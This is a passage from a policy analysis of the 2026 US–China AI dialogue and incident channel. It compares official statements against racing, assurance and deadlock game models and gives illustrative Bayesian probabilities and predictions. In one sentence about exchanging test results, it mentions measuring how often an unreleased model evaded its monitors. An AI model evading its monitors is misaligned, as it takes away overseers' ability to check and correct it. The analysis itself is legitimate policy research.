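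Brekelmans's description also fits the racing, assurance and deadlock models, because states in all three dislike being the only one with limits. He didn't say whether governments would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, which is the difference between racing and assurance. People also often use "prisoner's dilemma" for any situation in which countries would like to cooperate but fear being cheated. If an official would use the phrase with probability 0.30 under racing and 0.25 under assurance, and the two models started out equally likely, hearing it would raise the probability of racing from 50 to about 55 per cent.

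In the article with Sisson and Kahl, Xiao Qian, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls the AI rivalry a "security dilemma" and says that rebuilding basic trust is the only way out. That description is closer to the assurance model. It also suits Beijing's case against American export controls, because it treats the controls as part of the problem even if Washington means them defensively. Xiao may be right, but the choice of term is not independent evidence for the assurance model.

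An official's use of a model would be more informative in a private paper written before the decision, especially if the paper ranked the outcomes. A memo arguing that the United States should refuse the principles even if China signed and obeyed them would support the racing or deadlock explanation over assurance, whether or not it mentioned the prisoner's dilemma. The model could also influence the decision. An adviser who has learned from the prisoner's dilemma that the other side always defects might tell a minister that asking what China would accept is pointless. If the files contained that advice, and the government then dropped a plan to ask, the model would have helped to produce the behaviour it predicts.

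## The US–China superintelligence dialogue of 2026

For at least a year and a half after Lima, the sentence on nuclear weapons was the only concrete understanding about AI between Washington and Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By late November 2026, American officials counted three more: a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding that people will stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The episode is still under way, so researchers can't yet check explanations against its outcome, but they can write down in advance what each one predicts.

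### From Beijing to Shenzhen

On 14 May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. They planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious software flaws, and banks were hurrying to fix those in their own systems. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

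Relations were otherwise cool. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions and prosecutions from the same period, along with a memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an industrial scale.

Bessent had said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In July Quartz (2026) reported that China was still deciding which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political discussions. The two sides discussed AI in September, during trade consultations the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

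At the end of Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the dialogue to address best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agenda had therefore widened since May, when it was about keeping AI away from third parties, to include how the two countries handle their own systems. Bessent made no commitment to slow development.

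Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each government published

The table compares the two sides' accounts of the September and November meetings.

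| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Its status | "Established" | Agreed "on the establishment of" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Safety, November | Trump: some minimum guardrails would be good | Xi: guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
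| Military decisions, November | Bessent: people always involved | Not mentioned in Xinhua's account of the meeting |

The dialogue's name is misleading. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together, and they describe the same dialogue apart from this term. The phrase "SI risks" in an American document is therefore no evidence that its drafters expect AI to surpass human intelligence, just as the term 通用人工智能 in a Chinese plan is not proof of a plan for AGI.

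The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese text used "AI" throughout. Beijing may only have accepted that Americans would call the technology what they liked. Still, in this case Washington announced an agreement that Chinese officials did not follow in their own text, which is a reason for some caution about the military understanding.

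Bessent's interview is the main evidence for that understanding, which he describes in three ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then limits the rule to "major military actions", and later to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle might break the first version but comply with the other two. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima text's "human control", since an officer who approves a thousand targets in a minute is involved but has little control.

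In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", with no reference to armed forces. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's account has Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence but records no specific safety mechanism. Perhaps the presidents agreed on a sentence about military decisions and Chinese officials left it out. Or perhaps Xi made his usual general remark about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent added the military meaning.

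Suppose the first Chinese accounts would mention a firm agreement with probability 0.6 and would never mention a loose exchange of remarks. The absence of any mention then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the probability of a firm agreement from 50 to 29 per cent. The Lima meeting is a reason not to go much lower, because the first Chinese account of it was also incomplete, although it did contain the nuclear sentence.

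Even a firm agreement would be weak evidence about the wider race. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. If he is right, this would be a case of harmony, in which each side gave up something it did not want. A Pentagon directive had required human judgment over the use of autonomous weapons since 2012, long before anyone asked China to do the same.

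### Statements about keeping the lead

Four explanations could account for Washington's part in the dialogue. In the first three, officials wanted contact with Beijing because of their views on restraint, and their preferences follow the racing, assurance or deadlock order. In the fourth, the presidents mainly wanted results to announce, and officials gave little thought to restraint. The presidents could also have wanted results under any of the first three explanations, so the fourth applies only if the talks had little other purpose.

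In May Bessent said that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. This leaves open which side would have refused to talk. On 23 June he told the Economic Club of New York more clearly that China was willing to talk because the United States led, and that America therefore had to keep its lead. Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a hostile Chinese report of the speech, also reports that he called a Chinese lead the biggest risk in AI, ahead of safety or unemployment.

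Taken at face value, Bessent's argument makes American restraint self-defeating, because slowing down would remove China's reason for negotiating. That fits racing or deadlock better than assurance. But it would not rule out a limit that slowed both countries equally and kept the gap between them the same, which Bessent did not discuss. He was also defending talks with a rival to investors and business leaders, and an official who privately hoped for mutual restraint might still say "they need us" to protect the talks from critics at home.

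The public record can't show whether he is right about China's motives. China also held AI talks with the Biden administration in 2024, but it was behind then too, so there is no period with China ahead to use for comparison. Its officials had other reasons to talk. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated AI in the earlier talks much as it had treated climate change, as a subject where cooperation could steady the whole relationship.

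Bessent sounded more alarmed in September. According to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he told an event held by Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". Two months later, speaking to a committee that promotes good relations with China, he called for the wisdom to see where common purpose should outweigh competing interests. Neither remark does much to distinguish the racing, assurance and deadlock models, because falling behind alone is the worst outcome in all three, and each remark suited its audience.

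Trump's statements are more varied. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he would keep opposing guardrails, though out of context it could be read as a call to freeze the technology. He also said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is unclear from the remark whether he meant rules for both countries or for America alone. A president in any of the three models would refuse rules that bound only America.

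An interview that CBS released on 8 November is more relevant to the question. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* quotes Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but not rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He objects to the United States being the only one restrained. If he meant it, evidence that China was restrained too should make him more willing to accept limits, which is roughly what the assurance model predicts. But the statement also fits the racing model if he meant that he would accept only limits he could enforce on Beijing.

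His premise is also partly mistaken. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, though its rules mostly concern what companies may offer the public, not how capable a model may be. If an adviser corrected him and he became more willing to accept limits, that would favour assurance over deadlock. If he raised a new objection instead, that would suggest the Chinese rules had never been his reason for resisting limits.

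Ten days later, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he then told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what these would be. The two statements are compatible, because a government can reject rules written by an international body and still make a bargain with its main rival, as Washington did at Lima. Kratsios made the same distinction in September, when he backed dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance".

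In the APEC speech, Trump also called AI "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements. This is modest evidence for deadlock, because someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless may see little to gain from both sides slowing down, as in the low-risk version of the laboratory race.

The table gives illustrative probabilities for four of these statements. Each figure is the probability that the speaker would have made the statement to that audience if the explanation were true.

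| Statement | Audience | Racing | Assurance | Deadlock | Summit results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China talks because America leads (Bessent, May and June) | Investors and business leaders | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Guardrails could cost America its lead (Trump, September) | Americans, during a state visit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Guardrails are fine unless they put America behind (Trump, 8 November) | American television viewers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
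| No "globalist regulation" (Trump, November) | Foreign leaders, and supporters at home | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the explanations start out equally likely and the statements are independent, racing rises to 35 per cent, deadlock stays at 25, summit results fall to 23 and assurance falls to 17. But three of the four statements repeat the message that America must stay ahead, and they are not independent, because an administration that has settled on a message will repeat it. If that message is counted once, with the September figures, racing and assurance are each at 29 per cent, summit results at 24 and deadlock at 18. The apparent evidence against assurance therefore comes almost entirely from counting the message three times.

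The figures are also based on the assumption that the administration has one set of preferences. In May, Bessent, who described himself as a key figure in AI policy, told CNBC that he did not know about the Commerce Department's decision to clear Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200. His remarks are evidence of what the Treasury wanted from the talks, but the Commerce Department, which is in charge of chip sales, may have wanted something else.

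### What a wish for summit results explains

Four presidential meetings in a year create a steady demand for announcements. A report reposted in ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) found more pomp than substance in the September visit. The visit's other results included Chinese purchases of American coal and two pandas for an American zoo. In a November interview, Bessent called the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements but gave no specific results from the trade talks. An official in that position has a reason to make a vague exchange sound like an agreement.

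The months of preparation count against this explanation. Bessent raised the subject in May, and the Americans brought a specific proposal for an alert system to the consultations in September. A promise to keep talking would have been enough if they only needed a line for a fact sheet. On the other hand, the governments announced the channel without publicly settling what it was for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Negotiators would leave such details for later whether they were rushing to make an announcement or had only had one weekend to discuss them.

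A simple test would be whether the exchange planned for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions an exchange. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have treated the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

### Why an incident channel is weak evidence for assurance

An AI system that malfunctions, or that criminals have taken over, might attack another country's computers without any government ordering it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that governments already distrustful of each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A communication channel would let one government explain what had happened before the other retaliated.

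Both sides would benefit from this however hard they were competing, as the payoffs in the table of games at the start show. Suppose a channel makes a mutual race slightly safer, adding half a point to the payoff when both sides race. In the racing model, that payoff rises from 2 to 2.5. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so the state accepts the channel and keeps racing. In deadlock, where mutual racing was already better than mutual restraint, the payoff for mutual racing rises from 3 to 3.5.

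In the assurance model, the payoff from a mutual race also rises from 2 to 2.5. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is still 1 + 3*p* for holding back, but is now 3*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 0.5*p* for racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than 0.6, up from 0.5. The channel makes the race less dangerous, which gives each side less reason to leave it. Regular contact might also raise *p*, because officials who handle a few incidents honestly could come to trust each other. The channel would lead to restraint only if it raised *p* above 0.6.

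In the past, too, rivals have kept competing while they talked. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend modelling the AI talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They find that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them, none of which requires either side to want fewer ships or slower AI development.

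A government in the assurance model might be slightly more willing to agree to a channel, because it would also want to learn about the other side. If it would agree with probability 0.7, and a government in the racing model with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.17, and the agreement raises the probability of assurance over racing from 50 to 54 per cent.

Someone who hopes for restraint could answer that governments have to start with something easy. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition and notes that the two governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks. This is a sensible argument for having the channel. But if governments start with easy steps, those steps will look alike whether or not anything follows, so a researcher has to wait for steps that only some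 governments would take.

### Evidence that would count for more

In his speech, Bessent promised an exchange of best practices for testing models. This would reveal little, since companies and government institutes already publish many of their methods. Exchanging results would reveal more. If American officials told China how well an unreleased model could find software flaws, or how often it evaded its monitors, they would expose the model's strengths and weaknesses. A government intent on keeping its lead would hesitate to share such results, although it might share a frightening one to impress its rival. Either government could also choose which results to show, but this would be harder if both had agreed on the tests beforehand.

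An offer to admit inspectors to data centres would be stronger evidence against deadlock and the summit-results explanation. A state that preferred competition to mutual restraint would have no reason to offer inspections, and a president who only wanted an announcement could get one with a smaller concession. The offer would be much less help in distinguishing racing from assurance, since governments in both models might sign a treaty they could enforce.

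To separate the racing and assurance explanations, a researcher would need evidence that one side's restraint depended on the other's restraint but not on enforcement. For example, Washington might announce that it would hold back a certain kind of model for as long as China did, and judge China's conduct by ordinary intelligence. If the racing explanation were right, Washington would use the opportunity to pull ahead. If Washington instead kept its word for a year while it believed that China was doing the same, that would come close to a smoking gun for assurance. The same would be true if Beijing moved first and the roles were reversed.

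Such a policy would also have to require some sacrifice. A promise to withhold models that no company was ready to release anyway would again be harmony, as the military understanding probably is. The best evidence of sacrifice would be a company's complaint, with dates and figures, that the limit had delayed a product.

### Predictions to November 2027

The table gives illustrative probabilities for six events under each explanation of Washington's behaviour. Each figure is the chance that the public will learn of the event by the date shown, so it already allows for secrecy. The first four events count only if both governments confirm them, and the last two only if the American government makes the proposal publicly.

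| By | Event | Racing | Assurance | Deadlock | Summit results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Both governments' accounts of the Miami meeting refer to the AI dialogue or the channel | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 30 June 2027 | They have tested or used the incident channel | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 30 November 2027 | Officials have held two more sessions on AI, apart from any presidential meeting | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
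| 30 November 2027 | They have exchanged test results, not just methods, for at least one named model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 30 November 2027 | Washington proposes inspections to check a limit on advanced AI | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 November 2027 | Washington offers to limit or delay its own AI if China does the same, without requiring inspections | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

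A reader can score the table by starting with 25 per cent for each explanation and applying Bayes' rule as the dates pass. A working channel and regular sessions would tend to occur together, so the events are not independent, and it is safer to use only some of the rows.

If the two governments test the channel by June but exchange no results, and Washington makes no offer of restraint, those three rows give racing a probability of 34 per cent, assurance and deadlock 29 each, and summit results 7. A fairly successful year would then show that the talks had a purpose beyond publicity, but leave the other three explanations at about their starting probabilities. If Washington did offer conditional restraint, assurance would rise to 82 per cent.

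The military understanding needs a separate prediction because the question is what the presidents agreed, not why. By 31 March 2027, a Chinese government text might state that the two countries agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. The assumed probability of such a text is 0.60 if the presidents reached a firm agreement in Shenzhen and 0.15 if they had only a loose exchange. Its appearance would raise the probability of a firm agreement from the 29 per cent reached above to 62 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 16 per cent.

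The talks could also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. The Geneva channel of 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed. Another change is not due until 2029, but the current trade truce runs out in January 2027, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If either government publicly suspends the AI dialogue over trade or Taiwan, the second, third and fourth rows should not be scored, because such a suspension is about as likely under any of the four explanations.
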